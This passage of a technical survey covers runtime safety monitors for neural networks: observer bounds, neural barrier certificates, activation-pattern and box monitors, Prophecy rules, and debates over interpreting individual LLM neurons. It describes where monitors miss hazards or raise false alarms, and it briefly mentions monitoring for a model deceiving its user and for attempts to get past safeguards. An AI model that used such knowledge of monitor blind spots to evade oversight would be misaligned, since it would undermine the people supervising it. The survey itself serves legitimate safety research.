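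Before deployment, Xiang uses linear programming to find an L that satisfies a system of linear inequalities. One set of inequalities keeps the true state between the two estimates. Another keeps the gap between the estimates from growing without limit, since very wide bounds would be correct but useless for monitoring. If the network takes only measured quantities as input, the choice of L doesn't depend on the network, so Xiang argues that the method works for networks of any size.

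Xiang tested the observer on a simulated cruise control with six state variables (the position, speed and acceleration of two cars) and a controller with two layers of 20 neurons. The true values stayed between the estimates throughout. Wang, Li and colleagues got the same result in *Observer-Based Safety Monitoring of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems with Neural Networks* (2024) for a simulated lane-keeping system with four state variables and a smaller controller. Neither test included a fault or a dangerous situation, so they don't show whether a monitor using these bounds would give useful warnings.

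In *Runtime Monitoring and Fault Detection for Neural Network-Controlled Systems*, Lan, Zhan and colleagues (2024) did test faults, and they also replaced the auxiliary networks, whose bounds are loose for the reason given above. Their method gives every neuron a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not, and a solver finds the exact smallest and largest output over the input range. For a cruise controller with three hidden layers of ten neurons, this took 0.006 seconds on average at each 0.1-second step.

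Lan and colleagues added a small oscillating error to the acceleration command. The faulty command left the exact range, so the monitor detected the fault, but it stayed inside the wider range given by the auxiliary networks.

When the lead car reported a position that was wrong by up to five metres, neither method detected the error from the command alone. But the observer also predicts a range for the next measured distance between the cars, and with either kind of bound, the measurement fell outside that range. Such a reading proves that something is wrong, provided that the model and its assumed noise limits are right. When a range overlaps the unsafe region, Lan and colleagues describe safety as undefined, because the state may be unsafe or the bounds may be too wide.

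### Barrier functions

An observer shows where the system may be now or at the next step. To show that it will stay out of danger, engineers use a barrier function, B, which assigns a number to every state and meets three conditions:

1. B is zero or positive in every state where the system can start.
2. B is negative in every unsafe state.
3. Wherever B is zero or positive, its rate of change plus α(B) is at least zero, where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0.

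Suppose a robot moves along a track and must not pass the 9-metre mark. If x is its position, B = 9 − x is the distance left. With the simplest choice, α(B) = B, the third condition limits the robot's speed in metres per second to the distance left in metres. At the 7-metre mark it may move at up to 2 m/s, and at the 9-metre mark it must have stopped. If a controller satisfies the condition everywhere, the robot can never pass the 9-metre mark.

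Such a function is much harder to write by hand for a satellite or a drone, so researchers train a second neural network to serve as B, often together with the controller. They call the trained network a neural certificate. Training only encourages the network to satisfy the conditions, so someone must check that it does before it can certify anything.

Checking every state in advance quickly becomes impractical. If a check needs 100 points along each axis, a system with six state variables needs a trillion. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, point out that the system will only ever follow one path through this space, and they check the certificate just ahead of it. At each step, their monitor does the following:

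1. It reads the current state and computes a region that contains every state the system could reach within a set time. For this it needs a model of the system and limits on the control inputs, but not the controller's weights.
2. If the region contains no unsafe state, the check is finished.
3. Otherwise, it searches between the current state and an unsafe one for a point where B is zero. Around that point, as long as the same neurons stay active, the barrier network is a linear function, so the monitor can test the conditions as linear inequalities.
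4. It moves on to neighbouring areas, where one neuron has switched on or off, until it has covered the part of the boundary inside the region. If a condition fails anywhere, it issues a warning, which can trigger a switch to a backup controller.

Henzinger and colleagues prove that when the monitor gives no warning, the certificate's conditions will hold along the system's path for at least a chosen length of time. The proof requires each check to finish before the next reading. Each check must also look two reading intervals beyond the chosen time, because one interval passes while the check runs and another before the next result is ready.

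The monitor was tested on a simulated satellite approaching another, with six state variables and a reading every 0.1 seconds. For each barrier network, 323 simulations were run from random starting states, and the results were compared with those of a tool that checks all states in advance.

| Barrier network | Check of all states in advance | Runs with a violation, looking 4 seconds ahead | Runs with a violation, looking 20 seconds ahead |
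|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers of 8 neurons | Safe, after 50 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 4 layers of 8 neurons | Safe, after 253 seconds | 0 | 0 |
| 8 layers of 16 neurons | No answer after 2 hours | 5 | 164 |
| 16 layers of 16 neurons | Unsafe, after 6 seconds | 5 | 181 |

The monitor is most useful for the network with 8 layers, where the full check gave no answer and the monitor found real faults in the certificate. A fault means that the certificate's condition failed somewhere in the predicted region. That region includes many states the satellite would never have reached, so a fault doesn't mean that the satellite was about to leave its safe zone.

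The average check took less than 16 milliseconds, well within the 0.1-second interval. But the guarantee depends on the slowest check, and Henzinger and colleagues note that checks take longer near the boundary, where there are more areas to cover. They add that a system already close to the boundary may not have time to react to a warning.

### Retraining on the violations

The states where a certificate fails are also useful training data. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) uses them to repair a controller and its barrier function when engineers have no model of the system and can only run it and observe its behaviour.

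Without a model, the monitor estimates B's rate of change from two successive readings. If the robot on the track goes from B = 2 to B = 1.7 in 0.1 seconds, the rate is −3, and −3 + 2 is below zero. The monitor records a violation even though the robot is still 1.7 metres from the line. Yu and colleagues collect such states, add them to the training data and retrain both networks.

The main test was a simulated delivery drone flying among 1,024 others. Its original controller kept it out of the unsafe region 93.99% of the time. The monitor found 548 violations of the certificate over 1,000 flights, and retraining on them raised the figure to 99.13%. A simpler monitor that recorded only states that were already unsafe collected 878 examples, but retraining on those raised it only to 96.61%. These violations seem to be better training data because they include the moments before a collision,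 when a different action could still prevent it.

In a second test, a ship's controller was already safe almost all the time, so Yu and colleagues retrained only the barrier function, which then had far fewer violations. They stress that repair comes with no guarantee and could in principle make a controller worse, though they never saw this happen. After the drone's repair, the third condition failed about 9% of the time, so the new barrier function still did not prove that the drone was safe.

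### Where bounding stops working

The observers' controllers had at most a few dozen neurons, and the largest barrier network had 256. Interval arithmetic is fast enough for much larger networks, but its bounds tend to widen with every layer unless the network was trained to keep them narrow. Exact methods avoid this widening but have to search through combinations of active and inactive neurons. A good solver can usually rule out most combinations, but in the worst case it has to try them all.

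Most of these guarantees also depend on a model of the system. If the model assumes a dry road and the road is icy, the car may leave the computed bounds without the monitor raising an alarm. Comparing predictions with measurements, as Lan and colleagues do, can reveal some of these errors, but only in quantities that the sensors measure. Yu and colleagues don't use a model, so their method doesn't provide the guarantee.

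The most basic limit is that the hazard has to be expressed as a region of numbers, which is already difficult for an image classifier. A monitor can prove that no small change to the pixels would alter the label "clear road", but the label may still be wrong. To catch a wrong label, the monitor would need another sensor, as with the driver's head pose. With a language model, it is unclear even which inputs count as nearby, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request. Many designers therefore look for unusual activity inside the network instead, sometimes using interval bounds to decide how much variation to accept as normal.

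## Comparing activation patterns with those seen in training

Developers can record how a network behaves on photographs that it classifies correctly, and a monitor can then raise an alarm when a new input makes the network behave differently. This method doesn't require a list of the photographs that would make the network fail, which nobody can compile.

A simpler check relies on the network's own confidence. Image classifiers usually convert their final scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people often read as probabilities. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, gave 10,000 pictures of clothing to a network trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. For about 4,000 of them, the network assigned one of the digits a probability above 0.95. Many monitor designers use the hidden layers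 instead, because a network whose only outputs are the ten digits cannot label an image as "none of these".

### On-off patterns

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record which neurons are active:

1. Choose a ReLU layer close to the output, where neurons tend to respond to larger features of an image.
2. Run the training images through the finished network again. For each image that it classifies correctly, write 1 for every active neuron and 0 for every inactive one, and store the pattern under the image's class.
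3. Add every pattern that differs from a stored one in no more than a set number of places. The number of places in which two patterns differ is their Hamming distance.
4. In operation, take the class that the network has chosen, and raise an alarm if the new pattern is not in that class's set.

Suppose the layer has four neurons, the stored patterns for "car" are 1011 and 1001, and the tolerance is one. The pattern 1111 passes because it differs from 1011 only in the second place. The pattern 0100 triggers a warning because it differs from 1001 in three places and from 1011 in all four. The monitor accepts 2 of the 16 possible patterns with no tolerance, 8 with a tolerance of one, and 14 with a tolerance of two.

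A layer of 40 neurons has about a trillion possible patterns, so the monitor needs a compact way to store those seen in training. Cheng and colleagues use a binary decision diagram, which works like a flow chart that checks one neuron at a time. It can store 1011 and 1001 together as "on, off, anything, on". A lookup checks each neuron at most once, but the diagrams become impractical beyond about 200 neurons. For larger layers, the monitor covers only the neurons that most affect the class's score.

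Cheng and colleagues report how many test images triggered a warning and how many of those the network had misclassified. Their digit network had an error rate of 1.19%, and from this one can work out the true and false positive rates:

| Tolerance | Images flagged | Share of flagged images misclassified | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% | 6.9% |
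| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 31.66% | 16% | 0.4% |

With a tolerance of two, the monitor gives very few warnings. Nearly a third of them correspond to actual errors, but the monitor misses five out of six errors.

The other test used photographs of 43 kinds of German traffic sign, with a monitor for stop signs that covered 21 of the layer's 84 neurons. The monitor flagged 32.92% of the images with no tolerance and 4.58% with a tolerance of three. The network had misclassified 54.54% of the images flagged with a tolerance of three. Cheng and colleagues give an error rate only for all 43 signs together, so readers can't calculate what share of the errors this monitor caught.

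The monitor looks up the class that the network predicted, so a stop-sign monitor can catch another sign mislabelled as "stop" but not a stop sign mislabelled as something else. The second mistake is usually more dangerous, and catching it would require monitors for the other 42 signs.

### Boxes

An on/off pattern records a neuron as "on" whether its value is 0.1 or 50. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) keeps more information by storing the smallest and largest value that each neuron takes on correctly classified training images of a class. A new input passes if every neuron's value is within its range. Together, the ranges form a box with one dimension per neuron.

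Like interval arithmetic, checking each neuron against its own range ignores how neurons vary together. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and four training images of the same class give the pairs (1, 1), (2, 2), (8, 8) and (9, 9). Both ranges run from 1 to 9, so the pair (1, 9) passes, although no training image produced anything like it. Henzinger and colleagues therefore group similar training images first and build a box for each group. In this example, one box runs from 1 to 2 in both dimensions and the other from 8 to 9, so (1, 9) is outside both.

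Boxes are also quick to check. Monitoring four layers with boxes took two seconds for 10,000 digit images, while an on-off monitor on a single layer took 17 seconds. When Henzinger and colleagues tried to build an on-off monitor for a full layer of 84 neurons, their laptop ran out of memory.

They tested the boxes on digits, clothing, CIFAR-10 photographs and traffic signs. For each test, they trained a network on some of the classes and then showed it images from all of them. They chart the results separately for each number of known classes and don't give an overall detection rate. Adding the test images of the known classes to the data for the boxes necessarily removed the false alarms, because a box always accepts the images used to build it. But it often hardly changed how many images from the withheld classes the monitor caught, which suggests that many false alarms came from having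 too little data. With five known digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% also removed every false alarm.

Dario and colleagues tested monitors on a more realistic task, runway detection. One of their three monitors was a box monitor, which they ran on 2,212 simulated images of landings. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images. The monitor flagged about 20% of those errors and about 8% of the images the network handled correctly. Only 38% of its alarms were correct, less than twice the 20.2% expected from random alarms.

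### Provably robust monitors

A slight change in lighting can switch a neuron on or push its value just outside its range. Cheng (2020), in *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns*, encountered this problem on a laboratory race track, where a network used camera images to choose points for a vehicle to steer towards. Existing monitors could raise false alarms on around 1% of images, which Cheng considers unacceptable for automated driving.

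Cheng's solution is to store every activation pattern that a small change to a training image could produce. Interval bounds give the smallest and largest value each neuron could take if every input value shifted by up to a chosen amount. A box monitor widens its ranges to include these values. An on-off monitor records 1 if a neuron would stay on, 0 if it would stay off, and "anything" if it could be either. Suppose four neurons have the values 3, −2, 0.1 and 4 before ReLU, and each could shift by up to 0.5. The third neuron could then be on or off, so the monitor stores both 1011 and 1001.

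A monitor built this way never raises an alarm for an input within the chosen distance of a training input. This guarantee covers only false alarms. Enlarging the stored set can't make the monitor catch more hazards, and may make it miss some.

On the race track, the false positive rate fell from 0.62% to 0.125%. At ten images a second, that would mean a false alarm every 80 seconds on average instead of every 16. The hazards in the test included darkness, a construction site and ice on the track. Cheng reports that the detection rate stayed "roughly the same" but gives no figure, so it is hard to tell how much it dropped, if at all. Cheng also found that some monitors with no false alarms raised very few warnings.

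### Prophecy

A warning that a pattern is new gives no indication of what the network will do. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe a tool that connects patterns to outputs. It looks for rules of the form

σ(values in a hidden layer) ⇒ P(output)

where P is a property that the engineer chooses, such as "the answer is 5" or "the answer is correct", and σ is a list of conditions on individual neurons. Prophecy runs the network on a set of inputs, records the layer's values and whether P holds, and trains a decision tree to predict P from the values. Each path through the tree that leads to only one outcome becomes a rule.

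For a network that classifies digits, Prophecy found a rule in the last layer for "correctly classified as 5" that covered 4,332 training images. On new images, only correctly classified 5s satisfied the rule, and it covered 78% of them. A verification tool proved in 15 seconds that the network outputs "5" whenever the inputs and the last layer's values stay within the ranges seen on the 4,332 training images. The last layer has one neuron per digit, so hardly any computation remained between the rule and the output. For a rule about the digit 2 in the previous layer, the tool ruled out six of the nine wrong answers and ran out of time on the other three.

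At runtime, Prophecy can check each new input against rules for correct and incorrect answers, then label the network's answer correct, incorrect or uncertain. Rules for incorrect answers are harder to learn because a good network makes few errors. One such rule for the digit network covered 54 training images. On new images, 80% of its warnings were right, but it detected only 30% of the errors.

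Gopinath and colleagues also extracted rules from CLIP, a much larger model that matches images with captions, using pictures of cars and trucks. They had 48 errors to learn from and 263,168 activations per image. On the training images, the rule for errors caught 21 of the 48 with no false alarms. On test images, it caught only 4 of 49, and 36% of its warnings were correct. With so many activations and so few errors, some combination of conditions will fit the training data by chance.

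In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023), Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues used rules of this kind as runtime guards for TaxiNet, an experimental network that helps a taxiing aircraft follow a centre line. TaxiNet has 24 layers and takes a camera image as input (*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, 2023). It estimates the aircraft's distance from the line in metres and its angle to the line, and a controller steers accordingly. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), the main requirement, set by Boeing, was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the line.

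To analyse the whole system, Păsăreanu and colleagues replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often the network gives each estimate for each true position. They then calculated probabilities for the moving aircraft, and they report that guards can make the system safer. The table contains only the kinds of error that the network made on one set of images, so if those images were all taken in dry weather, for example, the calculated risk would not apply in rain.

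### The 2024 comparison

*Evaluating Deep Neural Networks in Deployment* (Pinconschi, Abreu and colleagues, 2024) compared Prophecy with two other tools for predicting a network's errors. SelfChecker estimates which class the values in each hidden layer most resemble, and raises an alarm if the estimates from most of the layers it uses differ from the network's final answer. DeepInfer infers conditions on the input by working backwards from the output. The study did not include on-off or box monitors, and two of its four authors had helped develop Prophecy.

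The main image test used CIFAR-10 and a network that was wrong on about 20% of the test images:

| Tool | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| SelfChecker | 64.0% | 3.0% |
| DeepInfer, modified for images | 89.5% | 26.7% |
| Prophecy | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Prophecy, balanced training data | 74.0% | 17.9% |

Prophecy did badly at first because the network was right on nearly all of its training images, which left few errors to learn from. Training Prophecy on equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers helped it catch far more errors, but it also raised many more false alarms. SelfChecker looks best in this test, but it took more than 22 minutes to check the 10,000 test images, compared with 26 seconds for Prophecy.

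DeepInfer's row is hard to compare with the others because its published counts add up to 4,401 errors, while the network made only 1,955 according to the study's own description. On 29 small networks for data such as credit records, DeepInfer did best on average, but it never raised an alarm on three of them.

Pinconschi and colleagues' attempt to reproduce earlier results is at least as informative as their comparison. They obtained almost the same figures as SelfChecker's developers, but matched DeepInfer's published results on only two of its four datasets. Neither tool could run on the other's type of data without changes to its code. The definition of a "positive" case also differed between the two tools, so the true positive rates in their papers were not necessarily comparable.

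### Unfamiliar inputs and dangerous ones

The main objection to monitors that look for unfamiliar behaviour is that they can flag unfamiliar inputs that are harmless and miss dangerous ones that seem familiar. Dario and colleagues found examples of both kinds of input when they added random noise to their runway images.

With mild noise, the network was still right on 68% of the images. A monitor that checked simple properties such as brightness rejected practically all of them, so it would have shut down a system that mostly worked. With severe noise, the network was wrong on 82% of the images. The box monitor flagged only 6% of these errors but 46% of the images that the network got right, which made it less useful than random alarms. This is probably because it examines values attached to each runway that the network detects, so it has nothing to examine when the network misses a runway.

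Dario and colleagues respond by separating the two questions. They reserve "out-of-distribution" for inputs that differ from the training data, and call an input "out of model scope" if the network gets it wrong. They argue that researchers should judge a monitor of internal values by how well it predicts errors, even if its designers intended it to detect novelty. Evaluating monitors this way gives a truer picture of how well they work, but doesn't improve them. Together, their three monitors caught about half of the errors but also rejected 39% of the images that the network had handled correctly. They conclude that systems with such monitors are not yet available often enough for safety-critical use.

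Another response is to tune the monitor until its warnings coincide with errors. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka propose increasing the tolerance gradually and checking the warnings on labelled images that the network was not trained on. In the digit test, this roughly tripled the share of warnings that were genuine, but it also made the monitor miss most errors. The tuning also assumes that images in use will resemble the labelled ones, whereas a monitor for unfamiliar inputs is needed because they may not.

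Prophecy learns from errors directly, so it doesn't need to treat unfamiliarity as a sign of error. But its rules cover only the kinds of error that developers have already collected. Lukina (2023), in *Combining Runtime Monitoring and Machine Learning with Human Feedback*, acknowledges that monitors may not recognise things beyond their specification, and proposes updating them after people have inspected a failure, which could prevent a repeat but not the first accident.

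The objection is weaker when the danger comes from damage to the network itself. *TERMon* (2026) describes a hardware monitor for faults in a network's stored weights. The monitor summarises the network's behaviour in eight numbers and checks them against trusted ranges. Harmful changes to the weights tend to produce unusually large activations, so unusual behaviour is a reasonable sign of danger in this case.

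A warning has a more definite meaning when the box is also part of a safety proof. In their tutorial, Cheng and colleagues describe how to prove that the later layers never produce an unsafe output as long as the values in a chosen layer stay inside the box. This proof is much easier because it can ignore the earlier layers and the millions of possible pixel values. The monitor then checks the proof's assumption on every input, and a warning means that the proof doesn't apply to that input.

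If the unsafe output is a steering angle above 10 degrees, a monitor could check the angle itself. The proof adds a guarantee, before deployment, that such an angle can't occur while the values stay inside the box. It doesn't help with mistakes in the earlier layers. For example, a pedestrian in dark clothing might produce the same values as an empty road, and the car would then steer straight ahead, well within the limit.

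A monitor that caught every error would still not distinguish dangerous errors from harmless ones unless someone connected the patterns to things that appear in a hazard analysis. *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) describes a version of Prophecy's method in which people label images by whether a recognisable feature is present, and a decision tree then finds neuron values that indicate the feature. *Ensembles-based Feature Guided Analysis* (2026) gives an example rule: an image shows the digit 1 if one neuron's value is at most 4.32 and another's is at most 1.94.

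With a similar rule for "person ahead", a car could raise an alarm whenever the rule is satisfied but the network outputs "clear road". The alarm would identify a specific hazard, even on a road that looks completely familiar. But it would work only if the network's hidden layers had detected some sign of the person that was not reflected in the output.

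## What individual neurons compute

A rule for "person ahead" works only if some of the network's neurons respond to people. With an image classifier, engineers can find those neurons by labelling pictures. A large language model can have more than a million neurons and much more varied hazards, so researchers have tried to describe every neuron once and then search the descriptions for whatever they need. Many of them gave up in the early 2020s because the neurons seemed impossible to interpret. Several studies in late 2026 re-examined whether neurons can be interpreted.

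### What a neuron reads and writes

Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward part, which handles one token at a time and contains the neurons. In many recent models, a neuron has three lists of weights, g, u and d, each as long as the residual stream. If x is the token's residual stream, the neuron computes the activation

a = SiLU(g·x)(u·x)

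and adds a·d to the residual stream. Both g·x and u·x are weighted sums of the entries of x, like the sum in the braking controller. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU:

SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

It is close to z when z is large and close to zero when z is very negative. Three cases show how the parts interact:

| g·x | u·x | SiLU(g·x) | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.7 |
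| −3 | 2 | −0.14 | −0.28 |

The weights g act as a gate. In the last row the gate is nearly closed, so the neuron does very little. In the second row the gate is open and the activation is strongly negative, so the neuron subtracts d instead of adding it. A ReLU neuron's activation can't be negative.

Because of these two signs, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, treat each neuron as two. When the gate is wide open, SiLU(g·x) is roughly g·x, so the activation is roughly the product of two numbers, p = g·x and q = u·x. Any such product can be rewritten as

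pq = ¼[(p + q)² − (p − q)²]

The activation is therefore large and positive when x points along g + u, and large and negative when x points along g − u. These two directions are nearly unrelated, so quite different text can produce a neuron's positive and negative activations, or poles.

### The half that inputs don't reveal

The traditional way to describe a neuron is to find the passages that activate it most. This covers g and u but leaves out d, which determines how the neuron affects the rest of the model.

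Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a language model with public weights. The neuron is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, it makes the model more likely to write "John" (the tool is called John the Ripper). Someone who looked only at the inputs would conclude that the neuron mixes two unrelated subjects, and an automated description of what activates it doesn't mention John.

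To read d, researchers convert it into words. A transformer's last step multiplies the final residual stream by a table, W_U, that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The older method, the logit lens, multiplies d by this table directly, which assumes that a direction means the same thing in the neuron's layer as in the last one. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduces, corrects for changes between the layers:

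1. For a given layer, measure how a small change in each entry of the residual stream would change each entry at the final layer, for the same token and all later ones.
2. Average these measurements over positions and over 1,000 prompts. The result is a table, J.
3. Apply J to the direction of interest, and then W_U. For a neuron's output this gives

lens(d) = softmax(W_U norm(J d))

Here norm rescales the list, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. Adding d would, on average, make the model more likely to write the highest-scoring tokens, now or later. The "John" neuron has to be read using −d instead, because its gate is open only when its activation is negative.

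The averaging removes effects that depend on one particular prompt. The readout therefore describes a general tendency, which may differ from what the neuron is doing in a given case. The J-lens can name only concepts that fit into a single token, and its results are mostly noise in about the first third of a model's layers. According to *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, it is a useful but limited tool, suited to generating hypotheses during an audit.

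### Writing and scoring descriptions

The standard way to label a component of a model is to combine its top-activating passages with a readout of the tokens it promotes (Goel, Kauvar and Turner, 2026). When there are a million neurons to label, a language model has to do the labelling.

A plausible label can still be wrong, and there are several ways to test one. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, used three of them on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with public weights. Tigges and colleagues work at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpreting neural networks. Their AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons after running experiments on them, and other models then had to use the descriptions:

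- **Detection.** A judge model reads the description and a passage, and predicts whether the neuron will fire. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model predicts the neuron's activation on each token. Tigges and colleagues switched the real neuron off, which made the language model's predictions worse, and put the simulated values in its place. For strong activations, this recovered 73% of the damage that could be recovered.
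- **Writing new text.** A model uses the description to compose text that should activate the neuron. Some of this text activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Simulation is the most demanding of the three because a description has to be right about both when the neuron fires and how strongly. Detection against random text is much easier. The label "mentions of Colorado" would pass even if the neuron fired only on Colorado's weather, since random text seldom mentions Colorado. An engineer using a neuron in a monitor would need to test it on near misses, such as a security course that discusses an attack without helping anyone carry it out.

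### Polysemanticity and superposition

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. In the best-known example, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A monitor that used this neuron to detect cars would also raise an alarm for cats.

*superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several concepts, from superposition, which is one possible explanation for it. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. For example, four neurons can represent six concepts if each concept uses a different pair. Each neuron then takes part in three concepts and looks polysemantic, although each pair represents only one.

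The scheme fails when concepts occur together. If "cat" uses neurons 1 and 2 and "car" uses neurons 3 and 4, a picture of a cat on a car activates all four. Two other concepts, one using neurons 1 and 3 and the other using 2 and 4, would activate the same four, so the activations don't show which concepts are present. Superposition therefore suits concepts that rarely occur together, which is common because most concepts are absent from most text.

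If networks work this way, describing individual neurons is a mistake, and researchers first have to untangle the combinations. Many now do this by training a second network, such as a sparse autoencoder. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (2026), Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues still describe the evidence for superposition as ample. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* (2025) reports that for AlexNet, another early image classifier, neurons gave a less complete and less understandable account than principal components, the directions in which the activations vary most.

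Shone and Dunlap list two further reasons why researchers turned away from neurons. Models seemed to represent the same concept differently from layer to layer, so a description that held in one layer might not hold in the next. Facts also seemed to be spread over so many neurons that no single neuron could account for them.

### The renewed case for neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) argues that researchers misread the early evidence. Cammarata, who also works at Goodfire, was one of those researchers and helped to find some of the original polysemantic neurons. The essay attributes most of InceptionV1's confusing neurons to flaws in the network's design. Later design improvements, with the same size and training data, raised the share of easily interpreted neurons in the last layer from almost none to 99–100%.

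Superposition predicts that a smaller network will pack more unrelated concepts into each neuron. Cammarata trained versions of the image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that the neurons in smaller versions covered broader concepts instead. A small network might have one neuron for all cars, while a large one might have separate neurons for many kinds of car.

Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Cammarata's 2023 project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

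The essay is informal and presents its argument as a working hypothesis. Its percentages depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one job. For instance, when a tool reported that a neuron for the *Titanic* had unrelated jobs, Cammarata looked closer and found that it was often detecting that the word "boat" came next. That interpretation seems fair here, but someone looking for a connection can find one between almost any two things.

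Cammarata also attributes many of the remaining mixtures to how neurons develop during training. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and ended up detecting "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Such mixtures are less arbitrary than those caused by superposition, and knowing their origin may help researchers understand the network. It doesn't help a monitor much, because a neuron that responds to two different things causes false alarms whatever the reason.

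Tigges and colleagues followed in November with measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this kind of model, a router sends each token to a few of many small groups of neurons, called experts. The chosen experts in each layer have 4,096 neurons in total. When Tigges and colleagues kept the 320 strongest activations and set the rest to zero, the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. If the loss had been 2, for example, a typical probability for the correct token would have fallen from 13.5% to 12.8%.

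Most activations have almost no effect on the average prediction, and the strong ones are easier to describe. Most neurons had a single role or one that mattered far more than the others. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a similar pattern in Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model. They tested how easily the passages that activate different components can be told apart. With only the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as the components of a transcoder, a second network trained to imitate the layer. With samples from the whole range of activations, neurons did noticeably worse. A monitor with a high threshold would rely on the activations that are easier to describe, but it would miss a hazard that appeared only as a weak activation.

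Like the overall error rates that Kurd and Kelly criticised, the average loss doesn't show where the errors are. The loss in the example above would rise by the same 2.9% if the correct token became about 330 times less likely in 1% of predictions and the rest were unaffected. However, Tigges and colleagues report only modest effects on the model's capabilities.

Shone and Dunlap answered all three of the older objections by studying what neurons add to the residual stream:

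1. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.
2. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.
3. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

The first result is compatible with neurons that respond to many unrelated inputs. The "John" neuron adds one concept, which is easy to understand once identified. A password-cracking detector based on this neuron would raise false alarms on text about the Bible.

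### A smaller share but a larger number

The figure of 320 out of 4,096 comes from one model. A group writing as inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 models with public weights. It fixed the permitted rise in loss at the same 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed for each token. In four families of dense models, which have no router and use all their neurons on every token, larger models needed a smaller share. In Gemma 3 the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell:

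| Family | Model sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

If each neuron had a ten-word description, describing what the largest Gemma 3 model does on a single token would take nearly three million words. Even if every description were perfect, nobody could read them all while the model was running, and a program that summarised them could leave out the part that mattered.

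inneratom-ai also found that the original figure left something out. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that processes every token, and Tigges and colleagues did not remove any of its neurons. With these included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. If one ranks all the neurons together instead of layer by layer, 12% are enough. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the way the router sorts tokens, though inneratom-ai has not yet checked this for the model that Goodfire used.

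This reply concerns how many neurons matter and doesn't settle whether each one is readable. inneratom-ai plans a separate test of Cammarata's 90% estimate. The count matters less for a runtime monitor that looks for one named hazard, because it may need only a few neurons. A claim that nothing dangerous is happening inside the model would have to cover every neuron the model uses.

### Readable neurons and complex behaviour

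A more serious objection is that researchers have not yet used readable neurons to explain the behaviour that worries safety engineers, such as a model deceiving its user over a long conversation. So far they have explained simpler behaviour. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether a model makes a verb agree with its subject. It also traced how a model gets from a city to its state and then to the state's capital.

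Shabalin and Piotrowski studied a behaviour closer to a safety problem. Gemma 3 27B can produce expressions of distress when a user gives it impossible arithmetic puzzles and keeps rejecting its answers. They traced which neurons were involved and found some that corresponded to apology and distress. However, they had used another language model to filter the candidates for neurons of this kind, so the result shows that the circuit contains readable neurons but not how much of the behaviour those neurons account for.

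testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire, proposes a simple test, which is whether an explanation tells us more about what the model will do than reading the prompt would. If a prompt is about Colorado, it is no great surprise that a Colorado neuron fires. The reply asks for results on attempts to get round a model's safeguards, on gibberish, and on patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt itself. These are the inputs on which a monitor would be most useful, and descriptions based on ordinary text might well fail on them.

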